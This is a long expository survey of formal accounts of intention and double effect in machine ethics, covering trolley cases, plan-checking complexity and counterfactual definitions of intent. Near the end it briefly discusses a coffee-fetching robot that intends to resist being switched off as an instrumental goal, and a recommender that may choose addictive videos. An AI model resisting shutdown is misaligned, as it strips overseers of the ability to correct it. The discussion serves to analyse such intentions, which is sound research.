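The terror bomber frightens the enemy by killing civilians, so on Foot's definition he intends the deaths as well as the fear. Bratman, in a passage that The Information Philosopher quotes, calls the killing an "intended means". Pruss (2006), in *Plans and their Accomplishment*, also accepts the old maxim that whoever intends the end intends the means. A modeller can apply this maxim in two ways. One is to add the harmful steps to the intention relation, so that the rule against bad aims applies to them. The other is to list only the final goals and have the program check the causal chain for harmful steps, as HERA does.

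### Listing the means or testing for them

Listing a harm as an intended consequence works better than testing whether it is a but-for cause when a plan fails. Suppose a terror raid kills civilians but does not break the enemy's resolve. A but-for cause needs an effect that actually occurs, so the deaths do not count as a means to anything, and the raid meets HERA's condition on means. If the deaths are listed as intended consequences, the raid has a bad aim whether or not it succeeds.

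A causal test would also miss an odd kind of intention that Pruss describes. Someone who will earn ten dollars for sending a nerve signal to their hand clenches a fist in order to send it. The person plainly intends the clenching, but a causal test would class it as a side effect, because the signal causes the clenching and so the clenching cannot be a means to the signal.

With listing, a person has to enter every step, so someone who wants an action approved can leave out the awkward ones. A causal test does not depend on the modeller's honesty in this way. It detects the false belief in the care robot's lie even though only Mr Smith's health is listed. However, it can also pick out steps that are of no use to the agent, such as the loss of morale that follows from the tactical bomber's raid.

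Nye's *Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism* calls a version of double effect "subjective" if it makes moral reasons depend on what the agent intends. HERA's condition on means is not subjective in this sense, since changing the list of intentions never changes its result. A later version for plans is partly subjective, because it tests only the causes of what the agent is aiming at.

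### A test for plans

*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) extended HERA's approach from single actions to sequences of actions. Judging each step separately can give the wrong verdict, because a step that temporarily lowers utility may be necessary for a much larger gain later.

Their models describe a situation by facts, such as "the lever points left". Each action has a precondition, which must hold before the agent can take the action, and effects, which may depend on the circumstances. Events outside the agent's control, such as the trolley's movement, happen at fixed times. Instead of the intention relation, the models include one goal for the whole plan, with no separate list for each action.

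Take a plan that reaches its goal. A fact m is a means to a goal e if

there is a set of actions in the plan such that, with m deleted from their effects, e is false at the end.

To find out, the program reruns the altered plan and skips any action whose precondition no longer holds. If it didn't skip these actions, deleting an effect would often make the rest of the plan impossible to carry out, and the question would have no answer.

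The rule against instrumental harm then forbids a plan if a bad fact that is true in the final state is a means to a goal. This rule is one of the five conditions in the plan version of double effect. The other four follow HERA's, except that they apply to the plan's actions and goals and use the total utility of the final state.

In the switch case, the plan is to pull the lever, and the goal is for the five to be alive. The trolley enters the side track at time 1 and kills the workman at time 2. If his death were not an effect of the plan, the trolley would still take the side track and the five would still live, so his death is not a means. The final state scores −1 + 5 = 4, and the plan is acceptable.

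In the footbridge case, pushing changes the large man from "on the bridge" to "dead on the track". An event at time 1 kills the five if he is still on the bridge. When the program deletes the effect of the push, he stays on the bridge and the five die, so his being dead on the track is a means to the goal. Lindner and colleagues also give pushing a utility of −1 in itself, so the plan fails two conditions, and a program can report both as reasons. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) extracts such reasons automatically, such as that a plan is unacceptable because it involves lying and lying is bad.

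### The lamp and the candle

An earlier workshop version, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel's *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2018), explains why the test reruns the plan. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had proposed a shortcut that counts one effect as a means to another if some action needs the first effect and a later action produces the second. The workshop paper applies this to a robot that announces tea, which makes Bob and Alice want some, and then serves Bob and afterwards Alice. Serving Bob requires that he wants tea, and serving Alice comes later, so the shortcut counts Bob's wanting tea as a means to Alice's having it. Rerunning the plan with Bob uninterested after the announcement shows that it is not a means, because Alice still gets her tea.

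The definition uses a *set* of actions because several actions can have the same effect. Suppose one plan switches on a lamp and lights a candle to make an object visible. Both actions light the room. Another plan presses a toggle switch twice, and its goal is for the light to end up off, as it began. The table shows whether each plan still reaches its goal when the program deletes "the room is lit" or "the switch is pressed" from some of the actions.

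| Effects deleted | Lamp and candle | Toggle switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | yes | yes |
| From one action | yes | **no** |
| From both actions | **no** | yes |

The program has to try deleting every combination of effects, because deleting them one at a time would miss the lamp and candle example, and deleting them all together would miss the toggle switch example.

This makes the test sensitive, perhaps too sensitive. Pressing the switch still counts as a means to the light being off, even though the light would have been off if nobody had touched the switch. Lindner and colleagues construct a more troubling example, in which an event brings about the goal if two facts are both true or both false. One of those facts is a harm, which the event will cause regardless. Both facts start out false, and the agent makes both true. Deleting only the harm leaves a mismatch, so the harm counts as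 a means and the rule forbids the plan. Yet if the agent had done nothing, the facts would have matched, the event would have brought about the goal, and the harm would have occurred anyway.

### Goals and other good consequences

HERA forbids a harm that causes any good consequence, even one that nobody intended. As *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) describes it, the rule that Berreby and colleagues use is equally broad. The planning version applies the test only to goals, so it forbids the terror bomber's raid and can accept the tactical bomber's. HERA would do the same if its condition on means covered only intended benefits.

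Looking only at goals would not have made the smart home's action acceptable. If the goal is safety, people still need the lights to leave, so the lights, valued at −1, remain a harmful means.

The planning version also has a gap that HERA does not, because it considers only harms that remain in the final state. This gives a sensible result for a surgeon's incision that heals, but not for a kidnapper who seizes someone, collects a ransom and releases the victim. The captivity is the means to the money, but the rule against instrumental harm does not apply because the captivity ends before the final state.

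Lindner and colleagues suggest, in discussing a different principle, that a modeller can add a marker, a fact that becomes true when a harm occurs and stays true. Here it might be "the victim was once a captive". This puts the harm into the final state but does not make it a means, because the ransom depends on the captivity rather than the marker. If the program deletes the marker, the family still pays. To make the harm count as a means, the modeller would also have to make the payment depend on the marker.

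### The cost of checking every combination

Lindner and colleagues worked out how hard it is, in the worst case, to check a given plan under each principle.

| Principle | What the program has to rule out | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No bad actions | a bad action in the plan | polynomial time |
| Do no harm | a harm that skipping some of the actions would have prevented | co-NP-complete |
| No instrumental harm | deletions of a harm that would defeat a goal | co-NP-complete |
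| Double effect | the same, along with four easy checks | co-NP-complete |
| Asimov's first law | any other plan that avoids one of the harms | PSPACE-complete |
| Utilitarian | any reachable state with a higher utility | PSPACE-complete |

"Polynomial time" means the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem. For a co-NP-complete problem, once someone points to the harm and the right deletions, the program can confirm that a plan is unacceptable by rerunning it once. Confirming that a plan is acceptable may require trying every combination, and nobody knows a method that avoids this in all cases. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard and probably harder. They need only a manageable amount of memory but may take an enormous amount of time.

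The time needed to check a plan for instrumental harm depends on how many of its actions produce the same harmful fact. If k actions produce it, there are 2ᵏ − 1 combinations to try, and each takes one rerun. A plan with a hundred steps and one lie needs a single rerun for that lie. If ten steps produce the same false belief, there are 1,023 combinations, and if forty do, there are about 1.1 trillion, which would take nearly 13 days at a million reruns per second. Most household plans should therefore be quick to check, and a designer mainly has to worry about plans that repeat a harm many times.

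Utilitarianism only involves adding up numbers, but it is harder to check than double effect because a utilitarian has to know that no other plan would end better, while double effect requires examining only the plan in question. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) considers a simpler version of that search, limited to plans of at most two different actions. With n actions there are n(n + 1)/2 such plans, or a manageable 55 for ten actions. However, this count treats "A then B" and "B then A" as the same plan, and the order of two actions can change what they cause.

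These results are about checking an existing plan. Many planning problems are PSPACE-complete, so a robot may spend far longer finding a plan than testing it for harmful means.

### Dead, or only on the track

Lindner and colleagues' model represents the large man being dead on the track as a single fact. They do not comment on this choice, but the footbridge verdict depends on it. The person who pushes the man needs his body to be on the track but does not need him to die, since the plan would work just as well if he stopped the trolley and got up unhurt.

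Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Foot raised it with the case of explorers trapped in a flooding cave by a large man stuck in its mouth. They could blow him up with dynamite and say that they wanted only to clear the opening and that his death was a side effect, but Foot thought that blowing a man up is "too close" to killing him for the distinction to matter. Jonathan Bennett argued that the terror bomber could make a similar excuse, since he needs the civilians only to *seem* dead until the enemy surrenders.

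Pruss replies to Bennett that the bomber has chosen to make the civilians seem dead by making them dead, and so intends their deaths. This is persuasive about the bomber but less so about the footbridge, where the man's death plays no part in stopping the trolley. The problem can also blur a distinction between cases that are traditionally judged differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the traditional contrast between an abortion that saves a woman's life and a hysterectomy that removes a cancerous womb and so kills the fetus. It seems that the death could count as a regretted side effect in both cases, or as an intended means in both.

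The following calculation applies the definitions of Lindner and colleagues to a model that they do not consider. It replaces "dead on the track" with two facts, one for where the man is and one for whether he is alive. Pushing now has two effects:

`man_position := on_track`
`man_alive := false`

The five die if the man is still on the bridge when the trolley comes. His death still has a utility of −1, and his position has no utility. Pushing has a utility of zero, so the verdict depends only on the means test.

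| Model | Effect deleted | Do the five live? | Is it a means? | Its utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | dead on the track | no | yes | −1 |
| Two facts | dead | yes | no | −1 |
| Two facts | on the track | no | yes | 0 |

In the new model, no harm serves as a means. The goal is good and the final state still scores 4, so the push meets every condition of double effect, even though the man dies exactly as he did before. Separating the means from the harm in this way can also change HERA's verdict.

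A modeller could restore the −1 for pushing. That forbids the plan, but only because someone has already decided that pushing is wrong, and the means test has no effect on the result.

Dennis and Fisher favour the same repair for the smart home. They would move the negative value from the lights to a separate consequence further down the chain, just as it moves here from the man's position to his death. The formal steps are identical, although the move seems reasonable in the house and looks like an evasion on the footbridge.

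Even if the intention relation included the means, the modeller would still have to choose whether to describe the means as the man being "on the track" or "dead". Bratman's tests favour the first, because someone who only wants to stop the trolley would not try to kill the man if he survived.

### How close is too close

Many philosophers have tried to show that the person who pushes the man must intend his death. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, which refers readers to a 2015 survey of the proposals by Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless, no clear solution has emerged. Markoč (2016) examines several of the proposals in *It's Not the Thought that Counts*. Under each, someone who intends one thing also intends a resulting harm if the two are linked in a specified way.

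| Proposed link | Markoč's objection |
|---|---|
| The push and the killing are one event | People can intend an event under one description only. Someone who saves five people need not intend to save a prime number of people. |
| The push logically guarantees the death | A miracle could save the man, so the killer would not have to intend his death. |
| The death follows in every similar situation | So does the death of the trapped workman at the switch. |
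| Ordinary people would find survival inconceivable | This is true at the switch too, and opinions change. Surviving gangrene was hardly conceivable before penicillin. |
| Being hit by a trolley naturally amounts to being killed | "Naturally" seems to mean no more than "by physical laws", so the link covers the switch as well. |
| A virtuous person who heard what was intended would expect harm | The reaction depends on how much of the story the person hears. |

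The recurring difficulty is that a criterion that counts the large man's death as intended when someone pushes him usually also counts the workman's death as intended when someone pulls the lever. Double effect would then forbid both actions, as it would if a modeller built the Woollin rule into HERA.

### Quinn on involving the victim

Warren Quinn gave up trying to show that the agent intends the death. He asks instead whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because involving them serves the agent's purpose, and whether they are harmed partly as a result. He calls this direct agency, and it does not require the harm itself to be useful. The person on the footbridge uses the large man's body, the explorers need the man in the cave out of their way, and Bennett's bomber needs the civilians to be under the bombs. In the switch case, the workman has no role in the bystander's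 plan. Quinn does not forbid direct agency outright, but he requires a larger benefit to justify it.

Neither planning paper contains such a rule, but it would be easy to add. The modeller would mark which facts are about which person. A plan would then involve a person directly if some fact about them is a means to the goal, whatever its utility, and the plan leaves them worse off. In the model with two facts, being on the track is a fact about the large man and a means to saving the five, and he ends up dead, so the push again counts as involving him directly. At the switch, the only fact about the workman that changes is his death, which is not a means, so the plan does not involve him directly.

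Similarly, the Kantian test by Lindner and Bentzen still counts the large man as a means after the facts are split, provided the modeller records that being on the track affects him. If the modeller records only that his death affects him, he is no longer a means on the narrow reading.

The main objection to Quinn is that people often seem to be right to involve someone in a harmful way. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield the others with his body. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation also involves the patient, and if the patient dies, the operation contributed to the death. Markoč's statement of the view exempts people who consent, which would cover the soldier and most patients. It would not cover a small child whose parent throws them from a burning building, where the better explanation is that the parent is trying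 to save the child from something worse. The rule then needs another exception for harms that a person suffers for their own good.

Markoč objects that the boundary of "involving" is arbitrary. An explorer who sets off the dynamite by pressing a switch intends to press the switch and foresees that a man will die, just as the bystander does in the trolley case. This objection does not seem convincing, because however the explorer sets off the explosion, the plan works only if the man is gone from the opening, whereas the bystander's plan would work with an empty side track. Markoč also makes a point that is harder to answer: if the man in the cave may refuse to be sacrificed for other people's purposes, it is not obvious why the workman may not refuse too just because nobody needs him.

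### Pruss on what the agent accomplishes

Pruss replaces intentions with accomplishments. An agent accomplishes whatever carries out their plan, however it is described. In one of his examples, a magnate promises to save a million people from famine if someone enters his zoo at night and kills the first mammal they see. The first mammal the visitor sees is the zookeeper. By killing the zookeeper, the visitor accomplishes a human death, because the mammal's death and the zookeeper's death are the same event. Pruss's principle makes the act wrong for that reason, even if the visitor sincerely says that they meant to kill a mammal and did not care whether it was human.

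For a modeller, this amounts to a rule against splitting one event into two, so `mammal_dies` and `keeper_dies` would have to be a single consequence with a single utility. The rule does not help in the footbridge case, because being hit by a trolley causes death and a cause is not identical to its effect. Pruss accepts this, but holds that whoever pushes the man accomplishes a grave danger to his life, though not his death, and that this is typically wrong if the man is innocent and has not consented. In Pruss's view, the bystander at the switch accomplishes only that the trolley takes a certain path, which is dangerous only because someone happens to be there.

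We can reproduce this in the model by giving "on the track" a negative utility of its own. The man's position is then both a harm and a means, so the means test forbids the push without any change to the definitions. Consent would again need separate treatment, since Pruss thinks the soldier is permitted to throw himself on the grenade.

The proposal's weakness is that it needs a theory of when two accomplishments are the same, which Pruss leaves for later work. If every description picks out a different accomplishment, the zoo visitor is innocent again, and Pruss admits that his principle would then justify almost everything. Bennett had raised the opposite worry. If too many descriptions count as describing one event, the explosion of the tactical bomber's bombs is the same event as the killing of the civilians, and the bomber is guilty too. Pruss replies that the explosion causes the deaths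 and so cannot include them. This protects the tactical bomber, but it relies on the same distinction between cause and effect that leaves the footbridge death outside the principle.

### The loop

Thomson's loop is a harder test for all of these proposals, because the bystander pulls the same lever but now needs the workman's body to stop the trolley. Lindner and colleagues do not model it. A simple version adds one event to their switch case, in which the five die at time 3 if the trolley is on the side track and the workman is still alive.

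Under their 2019 definition, the workman's death is unexpectedly not a means, so the plan is acceptable. The definition deletes effects only from the plan's own actions. The plan's only action is pulling the lever, which moves the lever and nothing else. The trolley kills the workman later, in an event outside the plan, so his death is not among the effects that can be deleted.

The same thing would happen if someone dropped the large man from the footbridge through a trapdoor. If the agent's action only opens the trapdoor and a later event leaves him dead on the track, the test cannot take the harm into account. An agent could therefore pass the test by using a machine to cause the harm.

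The preliminary definition in the workshop paper by Lindner and colleagues also deletes the effects of outside events. The next table compares the two definitions. "Split" means the model has one fact for the man being in the way and another for his being dead.

| Case | Delete from the plan's actions only | Delete from outside events too |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | side effect | side effect |
| Footbridge | means | means |
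| Footbridge with a trapdoor | side effect | means |
| Loop | side effect | means |
| Footbridge, split | side effect | side effect |
| Loop, split | side effect | side effect |

The wider test is clearly better for the trapdoor, and HERA gives the same verdict as that test in every row because HERA can intervene on any consequence. Neither test provides a good reason to distinguish the loop from the trapdoor. The narrow test accepts both and the wider test forbids both, until the modeller splits the facts.

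Philosophers disagree about whether the loop case should be judged like the footbridge case. Quinn's definition seems to treat them alike, since the bystander turns the trolley towards the workman so that his body will stop it. Pruss's account also seems to, because the plan now includes the collision that endangers him. But if Thomson is right to doubt that the extra track matters, a means test that forbids turning the trolley onto the loop gives the wrong verdict, even though it describes the causal chain correctly.

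## Deriving intentions from goals, beliefs and utilities

People who list intended consequences by hand can leave some out, as with the care robot and the smart home. Dennis and colleagues also found that users struggled to state goals for each action. The alternative is to compute the list from something easier to specify or observe, such as what a system is for, what an agent wants and believes, or how it behaves when circumstances change.

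### Juno's rule

In Juno, the goals of an action are the system goals that it causes:

(a, c) ∈ G if and only if c is a system goal and a ⇝ c

Suppose safety is the house's only system goal. During a fire at noon, attempting an evacuation gets people to safety, so safety is a goal of the attempt. With no fire, people are safe anyway, so the attempt has no goal. Juno rebuilds its model each time it reasons, so the same action can have different goals on different occasions, which a fixed list doesn't allow.

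The program tests every action against every goal, and its running time grows with the cube of the number of actions and consequences. Doubling the size of the model therefore makes the program take about eight times as long, which is manageable for a house.

The rule makes some mistakes. Unlike a fixed list, it assigns no goal to a failed evacuation in the dark, because the attempt doesn't make anyone safe. It also relies on but-for causes, so it can miss an aim when the outcome would have happened anyway. If the only goal of the crew of HERA's boat is the death of the biggest man, throwing him overboard doesn't count as aiming at his death, because he would have drowned anyway.

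The rule can also identify too many goals. Suppose a smart house is meant to keep people safe and save electricity, and it cuts the power during a flood to prevent electrocution. Cutting the power also saves electricity, so the rule lists both goals, although only safety was a reason to act. And if a designer lists only good outcomes as system goals, no action can count as having a bad aim, so the double effect condition against bad aims never rules anything out.

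### The games console

Dennis and colleagues tried the rule on a house that can switch on a games console for noisy children. It is nearly Christmas, and a parent wants either to wrap presents or to watch television. Whichever the parent wants becomes a system goal. Playing on the console keeps the children quiet, which lets the parent do it.

| | Wrapping presents | Watching television |
|---|---|---|
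| Does the console serve the parent's goal? | yes | yes |
| Are the children a means to it? | yes | yes |
| Does the goal benefit the children? | yes | no |
| Kantian verdict on the console | acceptable | unacceptable |
| Utilitarian verdict on the console | acceptable | acceptable |

The Kantian verdicts differ because the children benefit from wrapped presents but, in this model, not from a parent who watches television. Dennis and colleagues concede that this is debatable. The children's enjoyment of the game makes no difference, even in the evening when they are allowed to play, because it isn't a system goal.

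If the designer made it a goal, the console would cause it, and the children would benefit from a goal in both cases. The house could then switch on the console for the sake of the television. So the designer's choice of system goals can decide the verdict, much as Bob's choice of goals did when he gave Alice flowers. Juno reduces the number of such choices but doesn't eliminate them.

### What the agent would do if the outcome were settled

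A more ambitious approach derives intentions from what the agent wants and believes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, describe an agent by a utility function and probabilities over causal models and circumstances. They assume the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Roughly, the agent intends to affect an outcome if it would not have taken the action had the action made no difference to that outcome.

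These utilities measure what the agent wants, whereas the utilities in double effect measure how good or bad things are. A program that used one set of numbers for both could not represent a bystander who pulls the lever because he wants the workman dead.

Their definition also has a separate test for whether the agent meant to act. The agent must have had an alternative, and the action must have been, in the agent's own view, at least as good as any alternative. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a climber who could save himself by letting go of a rope that holds his companion. The thought upsets him so much that he lets go by accident. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat him as having no alternative at that moment, so under their definition he did not intend to let go.

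To find out which outcomes an agent intends to affect by an action a, the modeller proceeds as follows:

1. Calculate the expected utility of a.
2. Pick a set of outcomes and fix them at the values they would have if the agent did a.
3. Calculate the expected utility of each alternative with those outcomes fixed.
4. Check whether some alternative is now at least as good as a.
5. Check that no smaller part of the set would have been enough.

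If the set O passes the last two steps, the agent intends to affect everything in it. Step 4 is the inequality

EU(a) ≤ max EU(a′, with O as it would be under a)

where EU is expected utility and the maximum is over the alternatives a′ in the reference set, the actions with which the modeller compares a.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate the definition with Louis, who plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus will have lunch with Sibella. Rufus is ahead of Louis in line for an inheritance. Louis gains 100 if Rufus dies and loses 200 if he himself goes to jail, and he doesn't care what happens to Sibella. They don't give the risk of jail, so suppose Louis puts it at one in ten. Planting the bomb is then worth 100 − 20 = 80 to him. In a second version he gains 50 from each death, and planting the bomb is again worth 80. The table shows the value of doing nothing if some of the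 deaths were going to happen anyway.

| Deaths fixed | Louis wants only Rufus dead | Louis wants both dead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Rufus | **100** | 50 |
| Sibella | 0 | 50 |
| Both | 100 | **100** |

In the first version, Louis would stay at home if Rufus were going to die anyway, so he intends to affect whether Rufus dies. Fixing both deaths also gives 100, but fixing Sibella's adds nothing, so step 5 excludes it. In the second version, fixing one death is not enough to keep Louis at home. If Rufus were about to have a fatal heart attack, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and if Sibella were about to die, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. Fixing both deaths together shows that he intended both, whereas a simpler test that fixed one outcome at a time would conclude that he intended neither.

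The test can be much slower than Juno's because a program may have to try many sets of outcomes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which would probably make it harder than the co-NP-complete problem of checking a plan for harmful means. Usually only a few outcomes matter to an agent. If the program never has to consider more than k of them together, its running time is polynomial in the size of the model, with degree k.

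### The choice of reference set

The obvious reference set, every other action the agent could have taken, can give the wrong result. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with the example of Daniel, a philanthropist who values each school and each clinic at 1. Program 1 would support 5 schools and 4 clinics, program 2 would support 2 schools and 5 clinics, and each program has an overhead of 1. Program 1 is therefore worth 8, program 2 is worth 6 and doing nothing is worth 0, so Daniel chooses program 1.

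| Fixed at program 1's level | Program 2 | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 | 0 |
| 5 schools | **9** | 5 |
| 4 clinics | 5 | 4 |
| Both | 8 | **9** |

If the reference set contains both alternatives, guaranteeing the 5 schools is enough to make Daniel switch to program 2, where the extra clinic brings his utility to 9. The schools alone are then the minimal set, which implies that Daniel does not intend to support any clinics, and that seems wrong. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, neither the schools nor the clinics are enough alone, but together they are, so Daniel intends to support both.

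The first result is less strange if we take it to explain why Daniel chose program 1 over program 2. The schools are his reason, because program 1 is better than program 2 only on schools. Comparing program 1 with doing nothing shows why he is giving money away at all. People who ask what a donor intends usually, but not always, mean the second reason.

The intentions derived for an action can depend on which alternative it is compared with. For example, a man might choose between two jobs that each pay $1,000. The first would also impress his girlfriend, and the second would also please his parents. The money is worth 5 to him, impressing his girlfriend 3 and pleasing his parents 2, and working at either job subtracts 1. He takes the first job, which is worth 7 in total. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend, because staying at home would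 be at least as good only if he got both anyway (worth 8). Compared with the second job, which is worth 6, he intends only to impress her, because he would earn the money either way.

Sometimes the comparison has to include what other people think the agent should have done. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, someone can save George, or save both Tom and Jim but ruin a nice pair of shoes. This person values each life at 10 and the shoes at 10.5, and either rescue subtracts 1. Saving George is therefore worth 9 and saving the other two 8.5, so the person saves George. Compared with doing nothing, the rescuer intends only to save George. The intention to protect the shoes appears only when the choice is compared with saving Tom and Jim. If the shoes were going to survive regardless, saving Tom and Jim would be worth 19, more than saving George, so the rescuer also intends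 to protect the shoes.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recommend including the default action, the morally expected one, or both in the comparison, and they accept that people may disagree about the right model. This is reasonable, but it restores some of the discretion that deriving intentions was supposed to remove. For example, a defendant who wanted to hide an interest in the shoes would ask for the comparison with doing nothing.

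With reference sets, one can also describe the intentions behind inaction, which HERA's lists cannot do. The following calculation applies the definition to two bystanders who don't pull the lever, with pulling it as the only alternative. The first wants the five dead, which is worth 5 to him, and cares about nothing else. Refraining is worth 5 and pulling is worth 0. If the five were going to die anyway, pulling would also be worth 5, so he intends to affect whether they die. The second hates the thought of killing anyone. The workman's death would be worth −10 to her and the deaths of the five −5, so refraining is worth −5 and pulling is worth −10. If the workman were certain to survive, pulling would be worth 0 and she would pull the lever. She intends to affect only whether the workman dies.

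### From affecting an outcome to bringing it about

So far the definition only identifies which outcomes the agent was trying to influence. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives. If the patient dies in the operation, the surgeon did not intend that. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a second step. An agent intends to bring about a particular value of an outcome if:

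1. the agent intends to affect that outcome,
2. the agent thinks the action could produce that value, and
3. no other value the agent thinks possible has a higher expected utility.

The surgeon thinks the patient could survive or die and prefers survival, so survival is the intended value even if the patient dies. Unlike Juno's rule, this approach does not depend on the action succeeding.

The third requirement is awkward when the best result is unlikely. Under this requirement, someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the jackpot, and a doctor who thinks an operation has a 30 per cent chance of curing a cancer intends a cure. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think that "hopes" is a better word than "intends" in such cases, and that people may hope for any reasonably good result, such as ten years of remission.

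Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, identifies a different weakness, which is that the definition needs a utility for every combination of outcomes, including absurd ones. Ashton's example is a man who bombs his own plane to collect the insurance. To test whether he intends the payout, the modeller has to specify how much he would value receiving it if the plane had not exploded.

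If the modeller accepts such questions, the owner intends the payout but not the deaths. Suppose the payout is worth 100 to him, the passengers' deaths count as a loss of 20, and his alternative, going shopping, is worth 1. Bombing the plane is then worth 80. If the payout were guaranteed, shopping would be worth 101 and he would choose it, so he intends the payout. If the deaths were guaranteed but he still had to bomb the plane to get the payout, shopping would be worth −19 and he would still choose the bomb, so he does not intend the deaths. The loss of 20 is made up, but any loss small enough for him to prefer bombing to shopping would give the same result.

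Ashton thinks this is right as an account of direct intention but too lenient for criminal law, and so defines oblique intention separately. A side effect is obliquely intended if its probability is above some threshold, either given the action or given that the agent gets what they want. The second alternative matters if the bomb has only a 1.5 per cent chance of going off, because the deaths are then very unlikely given the action but certain if the owner is paid. This definition is closer to a draft bill that Ashton quotes than to the *Woollin* rule, because the bill considers what would happen if the person succeeded. Oddly, as Ashton notices, the definition implies that the bomber obliquely intends not to go shopping.

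Because the definition separates the two kinds of intention, a modeller could store them in two lists. A model of double effect would use only the direct intentions, while a model of the criminal law could use both. This avoids treating every side effect that is certain to occur as a bad aim.

### The lights in the burning house

The calculation here applies this definition to the smart home, which neither Dennis and Fisher nor Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do. It treats the utilities in Dennis and Fisher's model as the house's own. There is a fire at night, and the house turns on the lights and attempts an evacuation. Doing both has a utility of 9. The table gives the utility of each alternative when one consequence is fixed as it would be if the house did both. That consequence is intended, relative to the alternative, if this utility is at least 9.

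| Consequence fixed | Doing nothing | Lights alone | Evacuating in the dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Lights on | −1 | −1 | **9** |
| People can see | 0 | −1 | **10** |
| People leave | **10** | **9** | **10** |
| People are safe | **10** | **9** | **10** |

Compared with doing nothing, the house does not intend the lights to be on, because if they were on anyway and the house did nothing, everyone would still be inside. Compared with evacuating without switching them on, it does intend them to be on, because if they were already on, the evacuation would work without the house switching them on. Both options would then have a utility of 9, so the second result depends on the definition accepting alternatives that are equally good, not only better ones.

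Safety is on the derived list in every column, although it was missing from the list Dennis and Fisher wrote by hand. Its inclusion fixes one of the model's faults, but the lights are still a harmful means, and they are also a bad aim if the reference set includes evacuating in the dark.

Moving the −1 to the electricity, as Dennis and Fisher suggest, makes the evacuation acceptable whichever alternative the modeller uses. The lights are then, at worst, a neutral aim. The electricity never appears on the list, because using electricity without lighting the house would not help anybody leave.

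The care robot can only lie or not lie, and in its case the definition identifies the harmful means without help. Lying is worth 4. If the robot had not lied but Mr Smith somehow believed he had to save it from the junkyard, he would exercise and get well, which would also be worth 4. The robot therefore intends the false belief that HERA's list left out. The case of the lights is harder because they get people out only in combination with a second action. Doing nothing omits both actions, so comparing against it cannot isolate the purpose of the lights.

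In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), Ashton requires a definition of intent to imply that anyone who intends a result also intends the necessary steps towards it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition meets this requirement for the lights only if the reference set contains the right alternative. What the definition counts as intended also depends on the choice of variables. In Thomson's loop, if the model has separate variables for the collision and the death, the bystander intends the trolley to hit the workman but does not intend to kill him. If a single variable covers both, he intends the death, so deriving intentions does not solve the problem of closeness.

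### Outcomes as reasons

Ward and colleagues keep the idea of fixing an outcome but replace the second step. In their definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway.

When an agent acts for several reasons, the definition has to consider a set of outcomes together, as it did for Louis. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to pay less tax, and none of these reasons would have been enough alone. She also gets a newsletter. The smallest set of outcomes that would lead her to keep her money, if she could get them without giving, includes all three benefits but not the newsletter.

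Ward and colleagues' definition also selects circumstances, which is new. Their example is an algorithm that recommends videos and gains utility when the user watches. It can show something that matches the user's taste or something addictive. Sometimes a user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the algorithm even more utility, but the algorithm cannot cause this. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's second step counts only the best possible value, so it wrongly implies that the algorithm intends the user to "watch" while asleep and does not intend ordinary watching. Ward and colleagues fix the outcome only in the smallest set of circumstances that would make another choice as good. This set excludes the circumstances in which the user was going to fall asleep anyway, because they give the algorithm no reason to choose one video over another.

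They prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in Halpern's sense. The decision must be a cause in the agent's subjective causal model, which represents the world as the agent believes it to be. This is why Louis did not intentionally kill his uncle by running him over.

They also prove that, in a diagram whose arrows show what depends on what, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path of arrows runs from its decision to that outcome and on to something it values. A designer can therefore rule out the intention by removing every such path. If a path exists, some choice of mechanisms and probabilities would produce the intention, but the actual ones may not.

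The same condition identifies instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it get something else. Ward and colleagues describe a coffee-fetching robot that has to find beans, work the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it has finished. They argue that the robot intends all these steps, because it could skip any step whose result was guaranteed.

This argument also needs a suitable reference set. Suppose the coffee has a utility of 10 and each of the three steps reduces utility by 1, so the plan has a utility of 7. If the only alternative is doing nothing, guaranteeing the beans does not improve it, because there is still no coffee. If the alternatives include doing everything except finding beans, guaranteeing the beans raises that alternative's utility to 8, which is more than the plan's 7, so the robot intends to get them. A modeller who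 wants to know whether a robot intends to resist being switched off should therefore include a plan that differs only in not resisting.

### Testing a system by changing its situation

Nobody can read a utility function or a set of beliefs directly out of most machine-learning systems. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second definition that uses only behaviour. An outcome is intended if guaranteeing it in the agent's environment would change what the agent does, and no smaller change to the environment would have that effect. They prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that always responds optimally to changes in its environment and departs from its usual alternative only when it gains by doing so, conditions that real systems meet only approximately.

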